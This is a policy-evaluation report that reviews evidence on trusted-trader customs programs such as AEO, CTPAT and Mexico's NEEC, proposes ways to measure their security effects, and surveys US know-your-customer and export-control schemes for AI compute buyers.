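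The main difficulty is that better companies choose to join. *VIP Pass to Markets* (Emlinger and Guimbard, 2024) reports that in 2008, French manufacturers that would later gain AEO status had a median of 148 employees and €9 million in exports, against 11 employees and €60,000 for other exporters. Comparing members with everyone else would mostly measure that gap, so the better studies look for a closer comparison.

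### French manufacturers before and after certification

Emlinger and Guimbard followed 625 manufacturers that gained AEO status between 2008 and 2018, and compared each company's exports of each product to each country before and after certification. They used companies still waiting for certification as the comparison group and left out companies that never joined. The estimates control for tariffs, the company's productivity and changes in demand in each country.

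| Destination | Change in export value after certification | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | +4.4% | −0.4% to +9% |
| EU countries | +4.1% | −1% to +10% |
| Countries that recognize AEO status by agreement | −3.1% | −11% to +6% |
| All other countries | +7.3% | +1% to +14% |

The only clear gain is in exports to countries that do not recognize the status. The weak result within the EU makes sense, since goods moving between EU countries do not go through customs. The lack of a measurable gain in places such as the United States and Japan is harder to explain, because their customs services had agreed to treat certified companies favorably. Simpler export procedures in France might account for some of the gain elsewhere, but they should have helped exports to the United States and Japan too.

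Emlinger and Guimbard's main finding is that the gain depends on whether products face non-tariff measures, such as food safety rules and technical standards that imports must meet. Exports of products facing these measures rose by about 7.6 percent after certification, and exports of other products rose by 3.3 percent. The second figure is not statistically different from zero, so they conclude that certification helps only where such measures apply. The data support the weaker claim that it helps more there, because they are also consistent with a gain of up to 8 percent on other products.

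They argue that certification cuts the paperwork these rules create, so governments can expand it without lowering product standards. But they measured exports, not whether the goods met the standards. If certified companies face fewer checks, more substandard goods might get through even if the written rules stay the same. Measuring exports also doesn't establish whether certification improves security.

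Emlinger and Guimbard tested in several ways whether growing companies simply chose to get certified:

- **Earlier growth.** They checked whether exports were already higher in the year before certification. The estimate is 2.9 percent, which is not statistically significant but is two-thirds the size of the main result. The test can't rule out that much of the gain came first.
- **Early members.** Using only data from 2008 to 2011, they found a gain of 32 percent. They reason that the first companies to join could not have planned their exports around a program they did not see coming. But the EU passed the law behind the program in 2005, so companies had about three years' notice.
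- **Predicted certification.** They replaced actual certification with a prediction based on a company's past exports and its reliance on foreign sales. This gives a more than sixfold increase in exports, which is not believable. The method works only if past exports affect later exports solely through certification, and they obviously affect them in other ways.

The study also found no detectable change in companies' total exports, with an estimate of 0.4 percent and a range from about −8 to +10 percent. Certification may have raised exports of certain products to certain countries without noticeably increasing companies' total exports.

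Agreements between programs look more valuable. After the EU and another country agreed to recognize each other's trusted traders, certified French companies exported 19 percent more to that country, while other companies' exports barely changed. However, certified companies' exports were already about 15 percent higher in the year before an agreement. That estimate is imprecise, but the increase may have begun before the agreement. The 19 percent increase is also hard to reconcile with the table above, which shows no gain from certification itself in those countries.

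### Mexico's two kinds of trusted company

*Trust No One?* (Carballo, Schaur and Volpe Martincus, 2016) has an unusually good comparison group. Mexico began certifying companies under a security program called NEEC in March 2012. About 97 percent of NEEC's members came from an older program that gave certain companies, mostly large importers, lighter checks without any security requirements. The paper uses every Mexican export transaction from 2009 to 2014 to compare companies that moved to NEEC with those that stayed in the older program. Companies in both groups were large, known to customs and already favored, but only NEEC's members had to meet security standards.

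Their main estimate is that a company's exports of a product to a country rose by 73 percent once it shipped them under NEEC. The 73 percent applies to the value of exports, because their equation measures the change in exports itself. They seem to be mistaken in describing it as 73 percent faster growth, which would raise average growth of 3.8 percent a year by only 2.8 percentage points.

A certificate is unlikely to raise exports that much, and the method probably inflates the estimate. Carballo and colleagues compared products within the same company in the same year, counting a product as certified if the company shipped it at least once after joining. Suppose a company joins in June, ships one product to Chile every month, and stopped shipping another to Peru in February. The first product counts as certified and the second as uncertified. Because exports of the second have fallen,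 the certified product appears to do better even if the certificate had no effect.

The other estimates are consistent with this problem. The gain is between 14 and 22 percent without the comparison within companies, and 15 percent in a version that compares the two halves of a year for the same product and country. These figures are probably a better guide, although the simpler versions do less to account for better companies choosing to join.

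Customs inspected NEEC members' shipments slightly less often and cleared them slightly faster. The share of export flows in which officers inspected every declaration fell by 2.6 percentage points, and time in customs fell by 2.6 percent. For imports, the reductions were 1.1 percentage points and 1 percent. These figures measure what NEEC added to the older program's benefits, so a company new to both might gain more.

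Carballo and colleagues also estimated that exports rise by about 0.43 percent for each 1 percent cut in time at customs. A 2.6 percent cut would raise exports by only about 1.1 percent, so faster clearance explains very little of the gain, whether that gain is 15 percent or 73 percent.

They attribute much of the rest to reputation, arguing that foreign buyers see certification as a sign that a company is reliable. They found larger effects in distant countries, where buyers know Mexican companies less well, and in countries with their own AEO programs, but both differences are within the margin of error. If reputation is the reason, members profit because buyers trust the certificate, and buyers could trust it whether or not it makes cargo more secure.

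Companies that later joined NEEC already had fewer customs irregularities in 2009 to 2011, before the program existed. This is some of the best available evidence of sorting, meaning that the program attracted or selected companies that already followed the rules. The finding covers both serious and minor irregularities but does not report contraband separately.

Carballo and colleagues estimated that fewer and shorter inspections under the program saved Mexican customs about $520,000 a year in wages, while certifying companies for the program cost it about $422,000. At the salaries they used, the program freed the time of roughly 44 inspectors but took up the time of roughly 23 higher-paid officials. They count the difference in wages as a saving for the government and do not report whether the inspectors examined other cargo more.

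### Benefits for companies that customs never vetted

Most exporters hire customs agents to file their paperwork, and an agent can hold AEO status even if its clients do not. *Customs Agents and Trade Facilitation* (Chung, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) uses British customs records to study what happened when the EU and the United States began recognizing each other's trusted traders in July 2012. It compares exporters that used certified agents with those that used other agents.

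Three of the researchers, Chung, Elliott and Han, gave the results to a parliamentary committee in May 2026. Their *Written submission* reports that companies using certified agents were 31 percentage points more likely to start exporting a new product and 10 points less likely to drop an existing one. These companies' exports to the United States of products they continued to sell there rose by 11 percent between 2011 and 2013. *Three essays on the economics of traders and agents*, a University of Birmingham thesis, adds that most British companies count as "safe traders" only through their agents.

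It is unclear how the agents passed on the benefit. According to SupplyChainBrain (2013), the British International Freight Association complained that the agreement lowered risk scores only for certified EU exporters and manufacturers, not for freight forwarders and customs brokers. If so, an agent's certification gave American customs no reason to examine its clients' goods less. Instead, certified agents may prepare better paperwork, or ambitious exporters may choose better agents, who are also more likely to be certified.

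If certified customs agents do get lighter checks for their clients, more exporters benefit, but the vetting could become less useful for security. An agent sees the invoice and the declaration but often not the container, so an exporter that nobody has vetted could get trusted treatment by hiring a certified agent.

### Other evidence on trade and speed

Zheng, Han and Liu used customs data from 2002 to 2013 to study Chinese exporters. They matched certified companies with uncertified ones that had looked equally likely to join, according to Emlinger and Guimbard's summary, and found that certified companies were less likely to stop exporting. The effect was stronger for products sensitive to price, delays or procedures. Matching removes differences that appear in the data, such as size, but not unrecorded ones. For example, a company that expects to win a large order would have good reason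 both to get certified and to keep exporting.

Irfan (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of the Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) Program in Indonesia*, compared changes in imports at companies with and without AEO status and found that the status increased imports. *Trade Facilitation and Labor Demand* reports that certified Chinese companies hired more people, mainly because they exported and produced more. This comparison relies on the companies having had similar employment trends before certification.

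Studies of whole countries are less consistent. Bellezza and Staggs studied 147 agreements signed between 2007 and 2020 and found that trade rose between the countries involved, after controlling for each country's conditions in each year and for lasting ties between each pair. They warn that something else, such as closer relations between two governments, could have caused both the agreements and the rise in trade. Emlinger and Guimbard cite earlier research that found a gain from AEO programs within an eastern and southern African trade bloc, but none among members of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation.

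Governments and companies often report much larger gains in speed. According to Nigerian customs' own figures in BusinessDay's *Operating costs slash in half as duty remittances rise*, certified companies now clear cargo in an average of 41 hours, down from 168 before certification. In China Daily (2026), a manager at the German company Einhell reports that import clearance times fell by 80 percent after certification. Neither figure has a comparison group. If Nigerian customs also sped up clearance for uncertified companies, for example, the program caused only part of the improvement.

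These figures could still be broadly right, since a program can save much more time where ordinary clearance takes a week. Mexico's improvement may be small because its system already treated both groups well. But the smallest estimate by far is the only one with a close comparison group.

### What CTPAT members told the University of Virginia

CBP hired the University of Virginia to survey CTPAT members about costs and benefits. Between January and April 2007, 1,756 of about 6,000 members replied (Diop and Hartman, 2007, *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey*). Just over half of the respondents were importers, and the rest were carriers, service providers and foreign manufacturers.

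Members joined mainly for commercial reasons. Businesses overall rated faster and cheaper cargo release by CBP as the most important potential benefit, while importers most wanted fewer disruptions to their supply chains. Among companies other than importers, 62 percent said they joined mainly because business partners required it. Importers can therefore push the program's requirements onto truckers and factories that CBP could not easily reach, which could plausibly improve security. But many members joined to keep a customer, and they may meet only the requirements that the customer checks.

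Half of the companies met most or nearly all of the criteria before they applied. This limits how much the program could have improved their security and is more evidence that it attracts companies that are already careful.

Members nevertheless reported spending more on security. Importers spent an average of about $35,000 on supply chain security in the last full year before joining and $66,000 in 2005, and expected to spend $70,000 in 2007. Other companies' average rose from about $57,000 before joining to an expected $100,000 in 2007. This is the best sign in the survey that the program led companies to do more, but Diop and Hartman had no figures for non-members, and companies might have made some of the increase anyway in response to the 2001 attacks.

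Companies that gave figures spent the most on physical security, such as fences, locks and cameras, which averaged $38,471 when they joined, and on security staff, which averaged $40,441 a year. Carballo and colleagues cite a survey of about 140 AEOs in Latin America in which the median company spent $22,500 to get certified and $10,000 a year to keep the status, but some spent more than $1 million on certification. Small companies find these costs hardest to afford, and the International Chamber of Commerce's *Integration of MSMEs into Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programmes* lists a perceived imbalance between costs and benefits among the reasons they stay out.

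CTPAT's members were divided on whether it was worth the money:

| View of CTPAT | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| Benefits exceeded costs | 32.6% |
| Benefits and costs were about the same | 24.2% |
| Too early to tell | 26.4% |
| Other answers | 16.8% |

About 35 percent of importers said that CBP inspected them less because they had joined, by about half on average. If the other importers' inspections did not change, the average reduction across all importers was only 18 percent. Of members certified for over three years, 43 percent reported a drop, compared with 27 percent of those certified for under two. Among highway carriers, 42 percent reported shorter waits at the border and 44 percent saw no change.

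Savings on examinations alone probably do not cover the cost for a typical importer. The $46 million CBP says importers saved in fiscal 2023 averages about $14,000 per member importer, while importers in the Virginia survey had raised their yearly security spending by more than $30,000. The figures are 16 years apart and leave out benefits such as predictable deliveries and keeping customers. Those benefits must matter, because 96 percent of members said they would definitely or probably stay in the program, even though only a third thought it paid for itself.

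GAO cautioned that the survey had a low response rate and was not designed to assess whether security had improved. About 71 percent of members did not reply. If all of them thought that benefits exceeded costs, the share of all members who thought so would be 80 percent, and if none did, it would be under 10 percent. The true share is probably much closer to a third, because the mix of companies that replied closely matched the membership. But satisfied members may have been more willing to help CBP by replying, and the survey left out companies that had quit or never joined.

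CBP program staff specified that the survey should mainly examine how benefits related to costs, and the researchers developed the questions partly by interviewing 13 companies known to support the program. Some questions touched on security. Members named workforce security among the areas the program had affected most. Of the companies that already had a formal system for managing supply risk, 81 percent agreed at least somewhat that joining had strengthened their ability to manage it.

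These answers, like the similar ones in the 2010 survey, are members' opinions of themselves, and managers who have spent $70,000 on security have an obvious reason to believe it worked.

### Why less theft does not mean less smuggling

Theft is the security outcome that companies can most easily observe themselves. Emlinger and Guimbard expect certification to prevent some theft and loss in transit, and perhaps to lower insurance costs. Carballo and colleagues recognized that security measures could raise exports by reducing losses, even without any help from customs. A fall in theft benefits the company and its customers. It also suggests that the new locks and cameras actually stop people, which a validation visit can't test.

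The same measures can hinder smugglers. To hide drugs in a sealed container, a smuggler has to get into the yard and open it, just as a thief does. If theft falls because outsiders can no longer get in, tampering by outsiders should fall too.

Companies have their own reasons to prevent and count theft, because they lose goods they want. They may never know about smuggling. If a gang puts cocaine in a container at one port and takes it out at the next, every item on the invoice still arrives. A bribed employee with a key can do this despite better fences, and a company that is itself smuggling can guard its warehouse very well.

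Theft is also far more common than smuggling or terrorism, so changes in it are easier to detect. Suppose a company ships 1,000 containers a year, and thieves break into 20 of them. If better security halves that number, the company will probably notice within a year or two. If smugglers use one container in 2,000, the company carries contraband once every two years on average. If better security cuts that to once every four years, the company would need decades of perfect records to see the difference. It would expect to see no terrorist weapons either before or after joining a program.

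Thieves and smugglers may also respond differently to the program. Thieves can avoid a well-guarded warehouse and rob another, so theft at member companies can fall because it has moved elsewhere. Lighter checks may attract smugglers to members despite the better locks, so a member could lose less cargo to thieves but carry more contraband.

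## Why deterrence is hard to measure and which tests come closest

In its 2008 audit, GAO agreed with CBP that deterrence is hard to measure, because "the direct impact of a program on unlawful activity is generally unknown". But it insisted on outcome measures, since the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to assess a program's results against its purpose. Both positions are reasonable, because nobody can tell how many terrorists gave up on a plan, but customs can count common violations, and some research designs could show whether members' security has improved.

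### Deterred attempts leave no record

Customs can count the smuggling it finds but not the shipments smugglers decided not to send, so a fall in seizures could mean less smuggling or less detection. Suppose smugglers send 100 shipments through a port and officers catch 10 of them. If a program deters half the smuggling, seizures fall to 5 and 45 illicit shipments get through. If it deters none, but smugglers halve their risk of being caught by using members' containers, seizures also fall to 5, but 95 get through.

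Aviation security has the same problem. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reviewed six measures that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses to protect passenger flights. TSA had data on how well four of them detected or disrupted threats, but no data on whether any of the six deterred attacks. One of the six, the air marshal service, puts armed officers on some flights, largely to deter attacks. It cost about $800 million in fiscal 2015. Its officials pointed out that nobody had hijacked a US airliner since 2002, but they had no specific evidence that air marshals were the reason.

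Attackers occasionally reveal what deters them. TSA officials cited a 2014 article in an al-Qaeda online magazine that encouraged attackers to avoid airports with a certain security measure. This is better evidence than a lack of hijackings because it comes from the people TSA wants to deter. But attackers who avoid those airports may choose other targets, so the article is also evidence of displacement.

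### Attacks are too rare to count

Suppose that without any program, terrorists would attack through cargo once every 25 years on average. The chance of seeing no attack in 25 years would be e^(−1), or 37 percent, even if the program were useless. If the program halved the risk, the chance would be 61 percent. Seeing no attack in 25 years is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with a program that halves the risk as with one that does nothing. CTPAT turned 25 in November 2026, but a useless program would have to run for about 75 years before the chance of seeing no attack fell to 5 percent.

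The starting rate of one attack in 25 years is also a guess. Ireland (2011), in *The Customs Supply Chain Security Paradigm and 9/11*, a World Customs Organization research paper, points out that the September 11 attackers did not use cargo. US policymakers feared that later attackers would, and built the new customs controls around that fear. The fear may have been justified, but it was not based on a record of past attacks that could be used to estimate the risk. If the true rate were one attack in 500 years, even a useless program would have a 95 percent chance of going 25 years without an attack.

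Ireland also notes that customs needs good historical data to manage risk, and that officers detect too few cases of extremists using containers to provide that data. Ireland suggests that ordinary smuggling, stowaways and nuclear trafficking networks may offer some clues. These can show how easily somebody could get something into a container. They are a weaker guide to who would try, because a drug trafficker can accept losing a shipment, while a terrorist group may have only one weapon.

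Ireland expected the future of AEO programs to depend partly on their perceived successes and failures. But attacks are so rare that a program could look successful for decades without having prevented one.

### Which violations random examinations can measure

The number of random examinations that customs needs depends on how common a violation is. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in prevalence from *p* to *q*, at the usual 5 percent significance level, customs needs about this many examinations in each group:

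7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The prevalence figures in the table are illustrative.

| Type of violation | Fall in prevalence | Random examinations per group |
|---|---|---|
| Common paperwork fault | 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 | 2,300 |
| Drugs on a route that smugglers favor | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 | 4,700 |
| Less common contraband | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| Very rare contraband | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 | 4.7 million |

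For rare contraband, customs needs to find about 47 violations in one group and 24 in the other, no matter how many containers it has to open. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, that would take 9.4 million examinations across the two groups. According to GAO, just over 11 million sea containers arrived at US ports in fiscal 2007. If officers miss half of the contraband in the containers they open, the required number of examinations doubles.

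Customs can directly measure a program's effect on wrong tariff codes, false values and probably counterfeits. It could also measure the effect on drugs by sampling only the routes smugglers use most, though the result might not hold on other routes. Measuring the effect on drugs across all cargo would take at least tens of thousands of examinations. Customs can't measure the effect on terrorist weapons this way, and the best available evidence is indirect, such as how often a test item gets through undetected.

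### Smuggling moves elsewhere

A fall in smuggling among members could mean that smugglers switched to another route. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, measured such displacement among importers who evaded duties in the Philippines. The government hired private inspectors to check goods from nine places, mostly in East and Southeast Asia, before they left for the Philippines. It exempted shipments with a declared value under $5,000, so importers split their shipments or understated their value. The government lowered this threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and $500 in November. Goods from other countries did not face these inspections during the study, so Yang used them as a comparison group.

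Importers relied less on small shipments to avoid duty, but they moved other goods into duty-free export processing zones. This shift equaled 2.7 percent of all imports from the nine places. Yang could not rule out that total evasion stayed the same. The data covered only goods that passed through formal customs, so they would have missed any importers who began to avoid customs altogether.

Yang uses a model to explain why a crackdown can increase evasion. An importer who owes duty *T* and evades it on a share *s* of its goods gains *sT* − *cs*² − *F*, where *c* reflects how quickly the risks grow as the importer evades more, and *F* is the fixed cost of setting up the method. Its gain is largest when *s* = *T*/(2*c*).

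Take an importer who owes $100,000. The old method has a *c* of $100,000 and no fixed cost, so the importer evades duty on 50 percent of its goods and gains $25,000. A new method has a lower *c*, $80,000, but costs $10,000 to set up, so the importer would gain only $21,250 from it. If a crackdown raises the old method's *c* to $150,000, the gain from that method falls to about $16,700, so the importer switches to the new one and evades duty on 62.5 percent of its goods. An importer who owes $40,000 could not recover the set-up cost, so it keeps the old method and cuts its evasion from 20 percent to 13 percent.

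Yang found more displacement for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes, as the model predicts. Drug traffickers usually have far more at stake than importers avoiding duty, so they have more reason to pay for a new route. But displacement does not always cancel out the benefit of enforcement. Most of the earlier crime studies Yang reviewed found little or no displacement.

### Several controls work at once

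CTPAT began in 2001. Ireland writes that the United States began posting customs officers at foreign ports in 2002 and requiring cargo data 24 hours before loading in 2003. If smuggling fell in 2004, any of these three measures could have caused the drop. GAO describes CTPAT as part of a "layered" approach, in which each control is supposed to catch some of what the others miss.

The benefit of one layer of security also depends on how strong the other layers are. Suppose better security at member companies stops 20 out of 100 smuggling attempts. If later checks catch half of the remaining attempts, the program cuts the number that get through from 50 to 40. If later checks catch 95 percent, it cuts the number from 5 to 4.

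The US government has not fully assessed how well the layers work together at sea. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) found that the Coast Guard and its partners had a strategic goal for maritime security but no measurable targets for it. As of September 2025, the Coast Guard expected to include such targets in a plan due by the end of December 2026.

### Random inspections

A good evaluation has to separate a program's effects from those of other controls and of companies' existing habits. The best way to do this is to assign companies to different treatment at random. No customs service appears to have published a randomized test of whether a trusted-trader program reduces smuggling, so the best examples come from other fields.

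Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied 409 California workplaces that regulators had randomly chosen for safety inspections. Compared with 409 similar workplaces, their injury rates fell by 9.4 percent and their injury costs by 26 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 2 to 16 percent for injury rates and 8 to 40 percent for costs, if the published limits use a logarithmic scale, as they appear to. The study found no evidence that the inspections reduced sales or employment, or put companies out of business.

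The design was not fully random. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its causal evidence as "moderate". The researchers did not know the full list from which regulators had drawn the inspected companies, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other traits. Some companies in that group may have been on the regulators' random list but never inspected. Still, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the fall.

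The study also measured injuries from workers' compensation claims, which employees can file whether or not an inspector visits. Customs would find this harder to copy because it has no such independent record of contraband. A customs service could instead choose some members at random for extra security visits, then later examine equally large random samples of cargo from the visited and unvisited members. Comparing the two groups would show whether the visits reduced violations, but it would require the number of examinations shown in the table above.

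### A trust scheme for workplace safety

The Voluntary Protection Programs, which cover workplace safety in the United States, resemble a trusted-trader program. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts worksites with good safety systems from routine inspections but still inspects them after deaths, serious injuries or complaints. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) reports that the number of participating sites more than doubled, from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

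OSHA officials cited members' injury rates, about 50 percent below their industries' averages, as the best measure of the program's success. But worksites needed below-average rates to join, so members would have looked safer even if the program had done nothing. OSHA had not compared members with similar worksites outside the program.

The injury rates were also unreliable. GAO compared the rates that sites had reported with those OSHA found on its visits, using a random sample of members' files, and the two differed at 35 percent of the sites with data. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the program's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries. Trusted traders could have a similar reason not to report smuggling, since they can lose their status over an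 incident.

In 2007, 12 percent of sites in the program had a three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average, and OSHA's national office did not make sure that regional offices followed up. GAO also found 30 sites where 32 workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the program until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate fatalities. These cases show weak enforcement, but they don't show that member sites were more dangerous than other worksites. The program covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008, and a fair comparison would need death rates at similar worksites outside it.

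OSHA paid the polling company Gallup to evaluate the program. Gallup sent a questionnaire to the members that OSHA managed directly, and only 34 percent completed it. Two-thirds of Gallup's report covered mentoring and outreach. Gallup did not check the injury data members supplied or account for other possible causes of changes in their injury rates, and GAO judged the findings unreliable.

Measuring results was a much easier task for OSHA than for customs. About 4 million US workers were hurt or fell ill on the job in 2007, and inspections do not shift injuries to other companies, as they can with smuggling. The California study shows that researchers could compare similar workplaces using existing records. OSHA did not do this, which suggests that agencies sometimes lack evidence about trust schemes because they have not looked for it, even when they could have measured the effects.

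### Covert tests

Covert tests avoid the problem of rare events because the tester decides how many attempts take place. If a control misses 40 percent of test items and better security cuts that to 20 percent, about 80 tests in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. That is far fewer than the 47,000 random examinations needed to detect a fall in contraband from one container in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

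The results depend heavily on who runs the tests. TSA had its local staff test how well airport screeners spotted prohibited items, then hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports in fiscal 2015. GAO reports that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so TSA's own figures had probably overstated their performance. In 2016, TSA began sending teams from headquarters as a check on the local results. By 2017, it was running about 8,000 local tests and 4,000 headquarters tests a year.

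Ordinary proficiency reviews can make screening look better than covert tests do. On average, nearly 95 percent of TSA screeners passed each part of their annual review on the first try in 2015, while covert tests by the agency's inspections office that fiscal year found vulnerabilities. A CTPAT validation is more like the annual review, because the company knows the specialist is coming.

Covert tests could also check whether vetting works. TSA received more than 816 million passenger records in fiscal 2015 and checked all of them against its watch lists, but it could not measure how often it missed someone who was on a list. Customs has the same gap if it counts the applications it reviews but not the bad applicants it accepts. Submitting authorized false applications would give an estimate of how often it accepts them, at least for the kinds of deception the testers thought to try.

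GAO judged it impractical to test members' security directly, but CBP could ask members for permission to run covert tests at US sites, perhaps as a condition of the highest tier. If only confident companies agreed, the results would be too favorable, so CBP would have to require permission from every member in that tier.

A covert test measures how likely an attempt is to succeed, but not how many people will try. Researchers at CREATE, a center funded by the Department of Homeland Security, suggested letting testers choose their own method of attack. If testers who knew the system avoided members' containers, that would suggest members' security deters people. If they chose members' containers because of the lighter checks, that would be a warning of displacement. Testers don't face prison, though, so their choices may differ from those of real smugglers.

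From 2018 to 2021, TSA analysts examined how attackers might respond to changes in how visible, frequent or predictable a security measure is. In 2021, the department studied whether it could measure the deterrent effect of dogs that screen passengers. GAO closed its recommendation because TSA had pursued such methods, but GAO's summary of the work includes no estimate of how much any measure deters attackers.

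### Changing companies' status in stages

A customs service could learn more by varying when it admits companies it was going to accept anyway. Suppose CBP has 400 acceptable applicants and enough staff to admit 200 this year and 200 the next. If it chose the first group by lottery, the two groups should be similar on average, including in ways that no database records. CBP could compare them at the end of the first year, before admitting the second group. The French export study used companies still waiting for certification as its comparison group, but who joined first depended on the companies' own choices and the speed of the process.

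With only a few hundred companies, contraband would usually be too rare to compare, so covert tests would be a better outcome measure. The most practical way to find out whether a trusted-trader program makes companies harder to infiltrate is probably to admit applicants by lottery, then covertly test about 80 winners and about 80 losers, once each. This would not show whether smugglers moved elsewhere. To measure that, customs would have to introduce the program port by port and track smuggling at neighboring ports too.

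Taking status away could be just as informative, but ordinary suspensions are a poor test because CBP suspends companies after something has gone wrong. Suppose a shipping line averages two incidents a year and CBP suspends it after an unlucky year with six. It will probably have fewer the next year even if the suspension has no effect.

The Philippine reform is a better model because the government withdrew an exemption from a whole group of shipments on fixed dates, regardless of how each importer had behaved. Customs could suspend lighter checks for a random group of members for a few months. If the lighter checks had been attracting smugglers, random examinations should find less contraband in that group than among the other members. Companies would object to losing a benefit they had earned, so customs might have to compensate them.

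CBP's new rule for foreign importers could also provide some evidence, because it does not apply to US importers. Comparing the two groups before and after the rule takes effect in January 2027 would help separate its effect from general trends, but only if CBP has random examination results for both groups from before that date.

### Pilots alongside normal checks

Pilots let a government try lighter checks without removing the existing ones. In late 2022 and early 2023, the UK tested an "Ecosystem of Trust", in which trusted traders would share live supply chain data and use devices such as digital seals in return for easier border crossings. Six groups of companies took part, and all their goods still went through the normal controls. This protected the border, but it meant the pilots could not test how smugglers would respond to lighter checks.

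For the UK government's *The Ecosystem of Trust Evaluation Report* (2023), border officers looked at extra data on 37 shipments and rated how much it helped them decide which to check. They said the data would have made them more confident in every case. In limited testing, they also made some decisions up to 17 percent faster, though this may have been because the data appeared on one system instead of several.

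The evaluators expected greater confidence to lead to fewer mistakes, but they did not test this. Extra data can make an officer more confident in a wrong decision. In some cases, the tracking data showed goods leaving a shared warehouse, which was misleading about where they had come from. The officers who handled trucks arriving with their drivers had unusually little data to begin with, because the UK had temporarily waived security declarations for goods from the EU. The evaluators acknowledged that the benefit for this team would be much smaller once the waiver ended.

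The UK government concluded that the new approach was not ready to replace traditional border controls, and that the devices alone could not guarantee that nobody had tampered with a shipment. A more useful pilot would have two teams of officers review the same past shipments, including some in which customs had found violations, but show the new data to only one team. Evaluators could then count how many violations each team identified and how many compliant shipments it wanted to stop.

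## What evidence a scheme for pre-verified compute customers would need

A pre-verified compute customer is a buyer or renter of AI computing power that somebody vets once and then checks less on each transaction. It might be a company that buys thousands of AI chips for its own data center or rents time on chips through a cloud provider. The United States has created a status of this kind for data centers and proposed a related exemption for cloud providers. Both are new enough that officials could still build in the measurements that CTPAT lacks.

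### Rules and proposals as of December 2026

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it. They would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last in use. None of this would apply if a provider determined that a customer and all its owners were American.

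The part closest to a trusted-trader program was an exemption for providers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the Secretary of Commerce could excuse a provider from running an identification program and reporting on it, based on whether the provider had an effective program for deterring abuse of its services and cooperated with investigations. Other providers would certify their programs every year and report how many accounts belonged to foreign customers they had not verified, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024). Exempt providers would stop sending those figures, so the government would know less about them than about other providers.

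The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's entry, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis, which consisted of two executive orders. The president revoked the later one, on AI, in January 2025, according to a Trump administration (2025) notice. The earlier one, on foreign cloud customers, is still on the notice's list.

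The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a validated end-user program that let approved foreign companies receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the program to data centers that October, so that approved operators could get AI chips more quickly. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who qualifies, and the factors BIS weighs include operators' end customers and compliance plans. The host country must also give assurances about the technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). Approval covers specific sites, and under BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, an operator may move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites.

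In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* rewrote the data-center status as part of a worldwide licensing system. One of the new versions was open only to operators that owned their computing capacity, so a company that rented all its chips could not qualify, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, a notice to exporters. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 2025 vetting standards were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. They required a track record of physical, cyber and personnel security, or at least a credible plan for it. It is unclear how much of the data-center status survives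 the rescission.

The November 2026 rule also closed a gap that let Chinese companies rent AI chips in third countries when they could not import them. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. Since November 19, suppliers need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed added up across all the chips involved, or about 570 chips rated at 21,000 units each. The rule also requires licenses for AI chips sent to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts qualifying buyers with American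 headquarters if their suppliers report the transactions.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed vetting cloud customers according to how much computing power they use. Providers would check the owners, directors and stated purpose of any customer approaching a threshold, which could initially be the amount used to train GPT-4. They would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government, and the government could require them to refuse those customers access. Egan and Heim do not propose lighter checks for customers that pass, but a pre-verification scheme could use the same vetting.

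| Scheme | Who is vetted | Who vets | Lighter treatment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identification rule | Foreign cloud customers | Cloud provider | Exemption for providers that deter abuse | Proposed in 2024 |
| Validated data centers | Data center operators | Four US departments | No license for each shipment | Created in 2024, current form unclear |
| November 2026 rule | Data centers serving Chinese companies, and buyers in five countries | BIS, through licenses | Exemption for some American-headquartered buyers | In force |
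| Egan and Heim | Customers using the most computing power | Cloud provider | None | Research proposal |

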